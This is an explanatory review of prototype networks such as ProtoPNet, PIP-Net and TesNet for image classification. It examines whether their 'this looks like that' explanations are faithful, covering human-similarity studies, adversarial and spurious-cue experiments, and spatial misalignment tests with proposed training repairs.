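# Misleading prototypes and unfaithful patch visualizations in prototype networks

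## How does a prototype network classify an image, and what does its explanation claim?

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and classifies the image based on how well they match. Given a photograph of a bird, it returns a species and an explanation made of pairs. Each pair shows a patch of the new photograph beside a patch from a training photograph, with a score for how closely the two match. The usual reading of such a pair is "this looks like that".

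*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first network of this kind, now known as ProtoPNet. It was tested mainly on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has remained the standard test for its successors. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) collected 53 papers on such networks from leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images.

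The case for prototype networks came out of dissatisfaction with the usual approach to explaining image classifiers, which is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. A saliency method, for example, traces a score back through the network to rate each pixel's contribution. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that a separate explanation like this must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the model everywhere, it would be the model and nobody would need the original. She added that a saliency map leaves out what the network does with the pixels it marks. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same. She proposed building models whose own computation a person can follow, and for computer vision she pointed to the prototype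 network, which she had helped to design.

The prototype network also seemed to lose little accuracy. Chen and colleagues reported 71.4% on full photographs, against 70.4% for VGG-16, the ordinary network they built it from. On photographs cropped to the bird, the prototype network scored 74.5% and VGG-16 scored 76.4%.

Rudin wanted explanations to be faithful, meaning that they correctly report what the model computed, whether or not they look sensible to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to prototype networks. They also warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has checked it, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to giving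 a yes-or-no judgment. ProtoPNet's explanation comes from several different computations, so each part has to be checked separately.

### From photograph to class score

A prototype network first passes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through its backbone. This is a convolutional network, in which every layer computes each of its values from a small window of the layer below. Chen and colleagues used the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and added two small layers of their own. The output is a 7 by 7 grid of positions, called latent cells, each holding a vector of 512 numbers. The rest of the network uses only these 49 vectors, not the pixels.

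The prototypes are vectors of the same length, ten for each species and so 2,000 in all. For each prototype the network measures the distance d to every cell (d² is the sum of the squared differences over the 512 numbers) and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and the small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match (d² = 0) scores about 9.2. The score falls to about 4.6 at d² = 0.01, 2.4 at d² = 0.1, 0.7 at d² = 1 and 0.1 at d² = 10. The curve is very steep near zero, so reducing d² from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 to the score, while an equal reduction from 1.09 to 1 adds about 0.04. Near-exact matches therefore dominate, and a prototype that matches only weakly contributes almost nothing.

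Each prototype now has a grid of 49 scores, one per cell, called its similarity map. The network keeps only the largest score, which measures how well the prototype matched its best-matching cell but doesn't record where that cell is in the photograph.

In the last step, the network computes a weighted sum of the prototype scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Every species has a weight for every prototype, normally positive for its own prototypes and near zero for the others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Lincoln sparrow, using a version with 12 prototypes per species that was trained on larger images. A prototype from the wing and body of a Lincoln sparrow scores 3.758 and, after weighting, contributes 3.938 points. A prototype from the head scores 2.282 and contributes 3.101. The total is 22.749 for Lincoln sparrow and 14.891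 for the similar Henslow sparrow, so the network classifies the bird as a Lincoln sparrow. If ε was 0.0001 in that network too, the scores of 3.758 and 2.282 correspond to squared distances of about 0.024 and 0.11.

Later designers have changed individual components. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that use the angle between vectors instead of the distance, replace the single prototype vector with a probability distribution, or replace the plain maximum with a score that penalises background matches. Most of them still compare cells with prototypes, compute one score per prototype and take a weighted sum of the scores.

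### Where the prototypes come from

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, using only species names as labels, with no labels for parts such as heads or wings.

The first stage of training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, with the final weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. The training objective penalises wrong answers. A second term pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of the right species, and a third pushes all of the image's cells away from the prototypes of other species. These terms use species labels and distances between vectors, and none of them measures whether two parts look alike to a person.

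After this stage, a prototype is a vector near the cells of some training images but equal to none of them, so the explanation has no training image to show for it. The second stage, projection, replaces the prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training images of its species. Each prototype then represents exactly one latent vector from one training image, as Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) note in *Keep the Faith*. So when the explanation shows a piece of a training photograph, the number beside it measures the distance to a cell of that photograph.

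Without projection, the picture shown for a prototype would be of a patch whose vector is only close to the prototype. An earlier prototype network by some of the same researchers used a decoder to turn prototype vectors that weren't tied to training patches into pictures, but the decoder failed to produce realistic images of birds. Some later designers skip projection because the network is more accurate without it. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) do not count these networks as prototype networks of the same class, because their prototypes no longer correspond to image patches.

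Projection can map two prototypes to the same cell, which is harmless. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two prototypes of the common tern are identical, each with a weight of 1.323, so a reader can treat them as one prototype with a weight of 2.646.

In the third stage, Chen and colleagues keep the backbone and prototypes fixed and re-tune the final-layer weights, pushing the negative ones towards zero. They wanted the network to make few decisions of the form "it is this species because it does not resemble that one".

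### How the picture is made

To show which part of the photograph matched the prototype, Chen and colleagues upsample the 7 by 7 similarity map to the photograph's 224 by 224 pixels, interpolating between the 49 known values to produce a smooth heat map. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest values, and the user sees the patch inside it. They make the picture of the prototype in the same way, from the training photograph that supplied it, so both pictures in "this looks like that" depend on this procedure.

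Later papers give different cut-offs for "highest". *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) gives the 90th percentile of the heat map, but the original uses the 95th, as Wolf and colleagues and Carmichael and colleagues both report. The top 5% of the pixels number about 2,500, enough to fill a square 50 pixels wide, while the top 10% would fill a square about 71 pixels wide. The box has to enclose all of these pixels, so it can grow much larger when two distant cells score almost equally well.

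Stretching the map treats each cell as a separate square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the best match is in the second row and fifth column of the grid, the heat map peaks over pixel rows 33 to 64 and columns 129 to 160. Carmichael and colleagues point out that this is an assumption about the backbone, and that the drawing procedure is the same whatever the backbone does. They also object that interpolating 49 values into a smooth heat map of about 50,000 pixels suggests to non-experts that the importance of each pixel was estimated.

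A cell depends on its whole receptive field, the set of all pixels that can influence it. The field grows with depth. A value in the first layer of VGG-16 depends on a window of 3 by 3 pixels, and a value in the second on 5 by 5. Each time the network shrinks the grid, the field of later layers widens further. By the last layer, it is far larger than 32 by 32 pixels. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the field covers the entire photograph in most backbones in use, and averages about 70% of it in the backbone with the smallest field they found.

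The 32-pixel square is still plausible, because pixels in the receptive field do not all influence the cell equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel at the centre can affect the cell along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. They proved that in simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The part of the field with a noticeable influence is called the effective receptive field, and it can be a small fraction of the whole. It tends to grow during training and varies with the image. Upsampling assumes that it coincides with the cell's own square, but the procedure does not test this assumption.

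### Three claims in one sentence

The phrase "this looks like that," shown beside two patches and a score, conveys three claims that depend on different parts of the method.

The arithmetic claim is that these scores produced the decision. It holds by construction, since the class total is the weighted sum of the scores and anyone can redo the addition. In this sense, Rudin could call the explanations "the actual computations of the model". But the claim covers the full list of prototypes, and users normally see only the top few. The two Lincoln sparrow prototypes above supply 7.039 of the 22.749 points, less than a third. Soria and colleagues note that the number of prototypes needed to guarantee a decision is not known in advance, so a fixed number of displayed prototypes may not rule out a different class. The claim also doesn't cover the steps before the scores, where 13 layers of convolution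 turn the image into 49 vectors in a way that is as opaque as in any other network.

The similarity claim is that the two parts look alike. Projection guarantees that a high score means two nearby vectors, but whether the parts look alike depends on how well the backbone's distances match a person's sense of similarity. Chen and colleagues had some evidence of a match. The patches nearest to one of their prototypes all showed the white chest of a parakeet auklet, and those nearest to another all showed the body of a lazuli bunting. But they chose these examples themselves, and they also found prototypes that represented green background. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues later called the difference between the network's similarity and a person's a "semantic gap" in *This Looks Like That… Does it?* (2021) and built two experiments to expose it.

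The location claim is that the score came from the highlighted patch. This claim depends entirely on upsampling, which plays no part in the decision. Sacha and colleagues call it spatial misalignment when this claim fails because the score depends on pixels outside the patch shown to the user. Changing only those pixels can then change the score.

The similarity and location claims can fail independently. A patch may contain exactly the pixels that mattered and still look nothing like its prototype, but then the user can at least see that something is odd. Or the explanation may show two beaks side by side when foliage elsewhere in the photograph contributed much of the similarity score. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case for someone who has to act on it.

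## Do the parts that the network matches look alike to a person?

A pair of patches explains a decision only if the user can see what the two have in common. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore require that the network score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human. They compare the explanation to one person justifying a decision to another. When somebody calls a bird a sparrow because its head looks like a sparrow's, the listener can follow only if both find the heads similar for the same reasons. If the network matches the patches on something else, the user would have to look for it in the latent vectors, which no person can read.

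A user who reads a single explanation needs parts with a high similarity score to look alike. A user who wants to predict what the network will do with the next photograph also needs parts that look alike to get a high score. It is fair to test ProtoPNet for both, because Chen and colleagues wanted its reasoning to agree with how people describe their own thinking in classification tasks.

Taken literally, though, the requirement is too strong. It covers every possible pair of patches, including pairs that no camera would produce. It treats patches as either similar or not, with no degrees in between, and it assumes that an ornithologist and a beginner see the same resemblances. A network can also classify well without meeting the requirement. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) point out in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that the network's answer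 is right whenever a photograph lies closer to the prototypes of its own class than to all others, however little the patches resemble each other. They trained TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet, with a single prototype for each of seven kinds of cats and dogs. It reached about 88% accuracy, although its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

The requirement is also too weak in one respect. It tests only whether a person and the network agree that two patches match, although the argument for it concerns their reasons. They can agree even if the person is judging by the beak and the network by the grain of the photograph. A more useful standard would be that a person who studies a prototype can predict what it will match in the photographs the network is likely to be given, and that changes too faint to see do not alter the match.

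### Moving a head to the belly

Hoffmann and colleagues tested faint changes in an experiment they call "Head on Stomach". They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would make the same prototype match somewhere else, such as the belly. The search maximised this quantity:

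(average score in the target cells) − (average score in the original cells)

No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes slight changes to the pixels in the direction that raises the quantity and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Attackers normally use it to make a network misclassify images. Here the network still classified the noisy photographs correctly, but in one example the head prototype now matched the belly, with a higher score than it had on the head before the noise was added.

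To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified test images for each network and attacked the five highest-scoring prototypes in each image. They succeeded on 99.5% of the images with a ResNet-18 backbone and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. An image counted as a success if any one of the five prototypes moved to any other location in the image, so the success rate for a single prototype could be much lower. If the five attempts were independent, a 41% success rate per prototype would be enough to produce the 93.0%.

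Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images with such noise added, cut the attack's success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. But it also cut accuracy on clean images by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. Few people would accept that loss when an attacker can still move the explanations in more than a quarter of images.

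It is also unclear which part of the explanation failed. The receptive field of a cell over the belly usually includes the head. The noise may have made the belly feathers produce a head-like vector, which would be a failure of similarity. Or it may have let more information from the real head reach the belly cell, in which case the network matched a head with a head and the picture showed the wrong place. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise only to selected patches, but this does not rule out the second possibility, because noise on the belly can change how later layers combine the belly with its surroundings. They could have painted over the head in the noisy image to see whether the belly still scored highly, but they report no such check. The user gets an absurd explanation in either case, but the semantic gap may not be the only cause.

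### A cue that people overlook

The second experiment avoids this problem because the change affects the whole photograph. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the image. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their training photographs heavily, to a quality setting of 20%. The traces became a spurious cue, because they indicated whether a photograph showed one of those 100 species despite having nothing to do with birds.

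The networks learned to use the cue. The table gives their accuracy when the test images of the same 100 species are compressed, and on the original test images. The last two columns are for networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with a repair, described below.

| Backbone | Cue in training: compressed test set | Cue in training: original test set | Repair: compressed test set | Repair: original test set |
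|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 74.70% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 74.59% | 76.30% |

These averages understate the drop in accuracy on the compressed species, because the two test sets differ only in the photographs of those species, which make up about half of each set. For ResNet-18, accuracy on those species must have dropped by about 71 points, to 29% at most.

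The explanations did not show that compression affected the match. For a compressed photograph, the user saw a patch and a prototype that looked alike, with a high score. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the original photograph, which looks almost the same to a person, the score dropped sharply. The scores did not all fall in proportion, so different prototypes ranked highest. A user who saw two matching heads would have concluded that the heads explained the high score, and would have had no reason to suspect compression. Checking only whether the person and the network agree about a match would miss this problem, because here they agreed for different reasons.

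To fix this, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so that compression no longer predicted the species. Accuracy became nearly equal on the two test sets, and the scores changed much less erratically, though they still changed. Accuracy on the original images was at most about two points lower than with ordinary training. But this fix works only for a cue that the designer already suspects, and the explanations don't help the designer find one.

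### Is this only the usual fragility?

Both kinds of noise can disrupt neural networks in general, so the experiments may seem to reveal little about prototypes. When Hoffmann and colleagues used noise of the same strength to target the predicted class instead of the explanation, the accuracy of their normally trained networks fell to 0.0%. They acknowledge that both weaknesses were already known, but say that applying them to an interpretability mechanism was new.

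The results matter because an accuracy check would miss this kind of fragility, which is a better reason than novelty. Fragility in an ordinary classifier produces wrong answers, which people can count. In Head on Stomach, the answers stayed right and only the explanations changed, even though users were supposed to check the answers with those explanations.

Carefully optimised noise does not get into a photograph by accident, so Head on Stomach matters mainly where somebody has a motive to tamper with an explanation. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that an attacker can also make the explanations of newer prototype networks misleading, by manipulating their prototypes or planting hidden triggers. The JPEG result is more worrying for ordinary use, because compression could become a cue whenever a dataset combines several sources, for example if one hospital supplies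 most of the images of one disease. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that a bad match between two medical scans may be harder to spot than an equally bad match between a head and a belly.

### What people see in ordinary photographs

Neither experiment measures how often a match looks wrong when nobody has interfered with the data. For that, researchers need human judges.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) was the first such study of prototype networks, and it used CUB-200-2011. It recruited 50 people for each test through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and hid the species names. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. The figure for wrong predictions was the lowest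 among the four methods in the study, two of which explain with heat maps instead of prototypes. In another task, participants saw four predictions with their explanations and had to pick the correct one. With ProtoPNet, they picked correctly 54.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so the explanations carried some information.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototype comparisons in a decision tree, the correlation between human ratings and network scores was only 0.06. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree explanation from this study in which parts that may look unrelated to a person scored between 0.960 and 0.993 out of 1.

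The evidence about ProtoPNet is weaker than later citations suggest. Its scores are not comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues correlated ranks, with a negative correlation indicating agreement. They found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant, and concluded that there was a gap. But their p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what a correlation over only ten points would give. With so few points, even −0.52, which would be fairly good agreement, is not significant, so the test had little chance of detecting agreement if it was there.

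Davoodi and colleagues had two other objections: ratings on a fine scale are unreliable when people disagree about what each step means, and ProtoPNet's rectangles can cover far more of the image than the heat map does. In their own study, also on Mechanical Turk, they outlined the hottest region of the heat map and asked workers to make simpler choices. They tested six prototype networks and one method for extracting visual concepts, using images of birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs. They admitted only workers who had passed a qualification test.

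For the similarity test, each worker saw two pairs, each made of a prototype and the patch it had matched, and chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept, or answered "both" or "none". Over 1,984 comparisons, workers accepted only 40.41% of ProtoPNet's pairs. The best network, TesNet, reached 42.98%, and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, reached 31.71%. Davoodi and colleagues used the most important prototypes for each image, so these were not obscure matches. The layout may have lowered the figures somewhat, since a worker who found both pairs acceptable but one clearly better might have chosen only that one. Even so, this is the best evidence that networks commonly match parts of ordinary photographs that don't look alike to people.

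Workers rated the prototypes themselves much more favorably. When asked whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the object, they accepted 65.50% of ProtoPNet's, 89.56% of ProtoTree's and 95.18% of TesNet's. So even when a prototype clearly shows a beak or a wheel, the network may not match it with other beaks or wheels. Workers also correctly predicted ProtoPNet's decision 96.01% of the time from its ten strongest prototypes. But Davoodi and colleagues displayed each prototype's class number and relative strength, and used only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the decision. Workers could therefore get the answer by adding up the strengths for each class, without seeing any resemblance.

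### Telling the user what matched

One response leaves the network alone and adds the missing reason to the explanation. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered five properties of an image one at a time: hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. They shifted the colours to change the hue, for example, and warped the image along a wave to change shape. The importance of a property is the amount by which the prototype's score falls at the same location:

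importance = score on the original image − score on the altered image

To describe a prototype in general, they averaged this difference over the training images, giving more weight to images that matched the prototype well. They also tuned the five alterations so that each moved the latent vectors equally far on average, to make the importances comparable.

The method exposed several prototypes that a person would probably misread. One shows webbed red feet, but its score depends far more on hue than on shape, and it also matches red feet without webbing. Another shows a red eye and matches black-eyed birds, because the network responds to the light and dark stripes around the eye. A third comes from the green plumage of a spotted catbird and matches patches of other colours that have a similar dotted pattern.

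Nauta and colleagues did not test their explanations on users. They argued that people's opinions cannot show what a network responds to, and that there are no correct answers to compare the explanations with. That is a fair reason not to ask users what mattered to the network, but a study could still have tested whether the extra information helps users predict the next match. The list of properties is also fixed in advance, so in the JPEG experiment the method might have reported that texture was important when a user would probably have thought of feathers.

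*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) changed the network so that several training patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches share a shade of blue and differ in everything else, the user can guess that the colour is what counts.

### Training for matches that people recognise

In *PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues tried to remove the gap between what a network treats as similar and what looks similar to a person. They suspected that the gap comes from training with class labels alone, which assumes that images of the same class contain the same parts. In their example, the children in a set of cartoons are happy whenever a sun or a dog is present. A network that has to find what all the happy pictures share may learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog. The prototype predicts the class well, even though the sun and the dog don't look alike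 to a person.

PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before training on class labels. Training makes two versions of each image, altered mildly enough that a person would still find them similar, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. A second loss term makes the network use many prototypes instead of assigning every patch to one. Each prototype is a channel of the backbone's output, with no projection step, and the user sees the training patches that activate that channel most strongly.

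To check the result, PIP-Net's designers measured purity, which is how often the ten best-matching patches of a prototype contain the same labelled body part. PIP-Net scored 0.92 on the bird photographs, against 0.44 for ProtoPNet. Much of that difference came from a newer backbone, ConvNeXt, since PIP-Net scored 0.63 with the ResNet type that ProtoPNet used. Purity also only approximates human judgment. It treats a red head and a black head as the same part, and it rates a prototype for bright blue as impure even if every person would recognise it. The designers concluded that PIP-Net closes the semantic gap, but they did not ask people whether the matching patches looked alike.

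Later work suggests that the gap has narrowed but remains. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, found PIP-Net prototypes that mixed, for instance, heads with wings, and let users split them. Their method picks prototypes whose patches fall into separate clusters. The user sorts each prototype's patches into two groups, and the method then copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group. In a study with 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets, users found 91.7% of the selected bird prototypes inconsistent, and rated 88.3% of those they split as more consistent afterwards. The purity of the selected prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

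Participants saw only the ten most inconsistent prototypes for each dataset, so these percentages do not describe PIP-Net as a whole. Participants were also rating the results of their own corrections, with no sham split for comparison. People did not always agree on which patches belonged together. Two users sorted the patches alike 89% of the time for birds, but only 50% for cats and dogs.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing whether people can predict a match. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues showed 120 participants a prototype and a new image with four regions, and asked which region the prototype corresponded to. Participants chose correctly 60% of the time for PIP-Net, which was designed to match human perception, and 69% of the time for the new method, DisParQ. Guessing would give 25%.

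DisParQ learns its prototypes without class labels, from a large vision network trained on unlabelled images, and it assigns every location in an image to exactly one prototype. The drawback is that DisParQ passes its prototypes through a small transformer, another opaque network, before it classifies the image, whereas ProtoPNet adds up prototype scores. Pardyl and colleagues have to delete a part and run the transformer again to find out how much that part contributed.

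## Does the highlighted patch contain the pixels that produced the score?

Two patches that look alike to people can still mislead if the score came from pixels elsewhere in the photograph. Users can't detect this fault by comparing the patches. It may also have caused some of the odd matches in Head on Stomach.

### Why the grid need not match the photograph

Upsampling places a match by its cell's position in the grid, regardless of how the backbone computed that cell. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a small change to the backbone can break the correspondence between grid position and image position. Suppose the backbone's last step swapped the grid's rows and columns. The cell vectors would stay the same, so every prototype would keep its largest score and the network would give the same answer, but a match from the top right of the image would be shown at the bottom left. No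 backbone in use does this, but the example shows that a network's accuracy is not evidence that its patches are in the right place.

Ordinary backbones preserve the grid's spatial order, but in most of them each cell's receptive field covers the whole photograph. For earlier work, the lowest average receptive field that Carmichael and colleagues report is about 70% of the image, for VGG-19. Their own results include a lower figure, 52.5%, for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also used. Wolf and colleagues therefore overstate the case for the VGG networks when they write that each cell depends on the whole image in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

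Anyone can check the VGG-16 figure by working back through the layers. Each cell in the 7 by 7 grid depends on a window 212 pixels wide, centred on the cell's own 32-pixel square. The central cell's window covers about 90% of the photograph. A corner cell's window falls mostly outside the photograph, and the part inside covers about 30% of the photograph. Even in this comparatively local network, a pixel up to 90 pixels outside a cell's square can affect that cell.

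Carmichael and colleagues doubt that it is fair to tell a user that about 5% of the image produced the score. They show that pixels outside the highlighted box can contribute, but not how much they do. If the effective receptive field is small, the box could still be roughly right.

### A signal that ends up in the wrong corner

Wolf and colleagues proved that upsampling can highlight the wrong place, using a convolutional network small enough to work through by hand. The image is 3 by 3 pixels, all zero except for a 1 in the top-left corner. The network has two layers with one 3 by 3 filter each. Both filters are also zero except for a 1 at the top left, so each copies the top-left value of the window it covers. A border of zeros around the image lets the filter sit over pixels at the edge.

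The first layer applies its filter at all nine positions. When the filter is centred on the middle pixel, it covers the whole image and copies the 1 from the top-left corner. At the other eight positions, it copies a zero. The 1 is therefore in the middle of the layer's output.

The second layer moves its filter two pixels at a time, so the filter stops only at the four corners and produces a 2 by 2 map. At each stop, it copies the top-left value of its window. At the bottom-right corner, that value is the 1 in the middle, which goes into the bottom-right cell of the map. At the other three corners, it is a zero from the border.

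```
image      after layer 1    after layer 2
1 0 0      0 0 0            0 0
0 0 0      0 1 0            0 1
0 0 0      0 0 0
```

Upsampling this map highlights the bottom right of the image, although the top-left pixel produced the entire signal. Changing the bottom-right pixels would not change the map, because its bottom-right cell copies the top-left pixel and its other three cells stay at zero.

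The example shows that a convolutional backbone does not have to keep signals in place, so anyone who trusts the patches needs evidence about the particular network. But it doesn't establish how often trained networks misplace a match, because Wolf and colleagues chose two filters that shift the signal in the same direction, while a trained layer has many filters whose shifts may largely cancel out. Training doesn't enforce this cancellation, though, since no term in ProtoPNet's objective refers to a position in the photograph.

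### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha and colleagues measured the problem in trained networks. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that any alteration outside the highlighted area can cause. Nobody can try every alteration, so their test searches for a damaging one:

1. Run the network on a test photograph and select the prototype with the highest score.
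2. Upsample its similarity map and draw the box around the top 10% of values.
3. Alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps that each lower the prototype's score. The search method is projected gradient descent, as in Head on Stomach.
4. Run the network on the altered photograph, draw a new box for the same prototype and compare.

ProtoPNet's score is the largest value in the similarity map, so a new match elsewhere could only raise it. The score can fall only if changes outside the box affect the best-matching cell inside it.

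Three measures describe the damage, each averaged over the test photographs. Location change compares the two boxes:

location change = 1 − (area that the boxes share) / (area that they cover together)

Boxes that don't overlap score 100%. Two square boxes 71 pixels wide score 24% if one lies about 10 pixels to the side of the other. Activation change is the share of the score that disappears:

activation change = (old score − new score) / old score

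Rank change is the number of prototypes from other species that overtake the selected one, which starts in first place. Sacha and colleagues also recorded accuracy before and after the alteration. The table gives their results on CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
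|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 places | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 places | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 places | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 places | 82.5% | 70.4% |

ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost almost a quarter of its score, although every pixel in the box shown to the user stayed the same. A loss of that size would lower the score of the Lincoln sparrow's wing prototype from 3.758 to about 2.87. Accuracy also fell by 8.2 points, even though the search targeted one prototype's score rather than the predicted species.

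TesNet looks far better on activation change, but part of the difference comes from how the two networks compute similarity. ProtoPNet computes its score with a logarithmic function of distance, which is so steep near zero that raising the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the score by 15%. TesNet projects the cell vector onto the prototype instead. When Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's special training terms, its activation change stayed low, at about 2%, so they attributed the low value to the similarity function. The same disturbance to a cell could therefore cause a much larger percentage change in ProtoPNet's score than in TesNet's. TesNet's lead is smaller on measures that depend less on the scale of the scores. Its boxes still moved by 16.0%, and its accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

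The backbone also matters. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% and its location change 17.9%. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG's narrower receptive field, which fits the calculations of Carmichael and colleagues, who found a receptive field of 52.5% for VGG-16 and 100% for ResNet-34. The 23.7% figure therefore should not be applied to the VGG-16 version of ProtoPNet, although that version's accuracy still fell from 71.0% to 64.9%. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models, the activation change reached 28.4%.

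### Training the network to rely on the patch

Sacha and colleagues proposed a two-part repair. The first part is an alignment loss. For each training photograph, the method picks a random prototype of the correct species, blacks out everything in the photograph outside the top 10% of that prototype's heat map, and runs the network again. The loss is the distance between the similarity maps from the two runs, multiplied by a weight. It is low when blacking out the surroundings barely changes the map.

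The second part is random masking, which doesn't use the heat map. In half of the training photographs, the method covers one to six rectangles with grey or noise. Each rectangle is 10% to 50% of the photograph's width and height. Any part of the bird may therefore be hidden during training, which encourages the network to learn more local prototypes.

With both parts, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, its location change from 24.0% to 8.5%, and its rank change from 13.5 places to 1.6. Accuracy before the alteration stayed at about 76%, while accuracy after the alteration rose from 68.2% to 74.0%.

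Masking alone achieved much of this, reducing the activation change to 5.0%. It also gave better accuracy than the full repair, with 78.6% before the alteration and 77.0% after. Masking adds almost no training time, whereas the alignment loss adds about 40%. But masking alone worked less well on the car photographs, where it left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28.3%. The alignment loss cut that change to as little as 1.7% without masking and 1.3% with it.

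ProtoPool hardly improved, with its activation change going from 11.2% to 8.4% and its location change from 31.8% to 30.0%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that its unusual scoring rule is the reason. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) defines the score as the largest value in the similarity map minus the average value. The average covers the whole photograph, so pixels anywhere can change the score. A box around the best match therefore cannot contain everything that produced the score, even if each cell in the map depends only on nearby pixels.

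### How much a falling score proves

The size of the permitted changes is unclear because Sacha and colleagues limit them to 0.4 in total and 0.01 per step without stating the scale of the pixel values. If the limit applies to each colour value and the values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 102 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which anyone would notice. If the code had already normalised the pixels in the standard way for these backbones, the limit corresponds to a change of about 23. Hoffmann and colleagues allowed a change of 8 on the same scale.

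If the score came only from the patch, even repainting the surroundings would leave the best-matching cell unchanged. The size of the change to the surroundings is therefore irrelevant to testing that strict claim, but it affects how serious the failure is. Losing a quarter of the score to changes nobody can see would be alarming, while the same loss after heavy visible damage to most of the photograph would be less surprising.

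The search also looks for the worst case, a pattern that exploits any weak connections from the surroundings to the cell, so the real surroundings may have contributed far less to the original score. The result could also be inflated if the network overreacts to small changes anywhere in the image. Running the same search inside the box would help show whether the score depends more on the patch than on the rest of the image. Schlinge and colleagues use a gentler test that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box. This is closer to the disturbances that might affect a photograph in use, but random changes tend to cancel out, so a network could pass while still depending on the surroundings.

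A low activation change does not prove that a patch is faithful either, since the search may have failed. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) applied the test to newer networks with vision transformer backbones. In their own network, also called ProtoQuant, activation changed by only 0.07%, but the boxes moved by 20.3%. They attribute the movement to the method of drawing the boxes. Alternatively, ProtoQuant's scores, which cannot exceed 1, may be so close to 1 that the search has almost no gradient to follow. For InfoDisent, an earlier network, activation and location both changed by less than 0.4%, but accuracy fell from 83.66% to 67.21%, possibly because its scores are so close together that tiny changes reorder them. Neither network's activation change can safely be compared with ProtoPNet's 23.7%.

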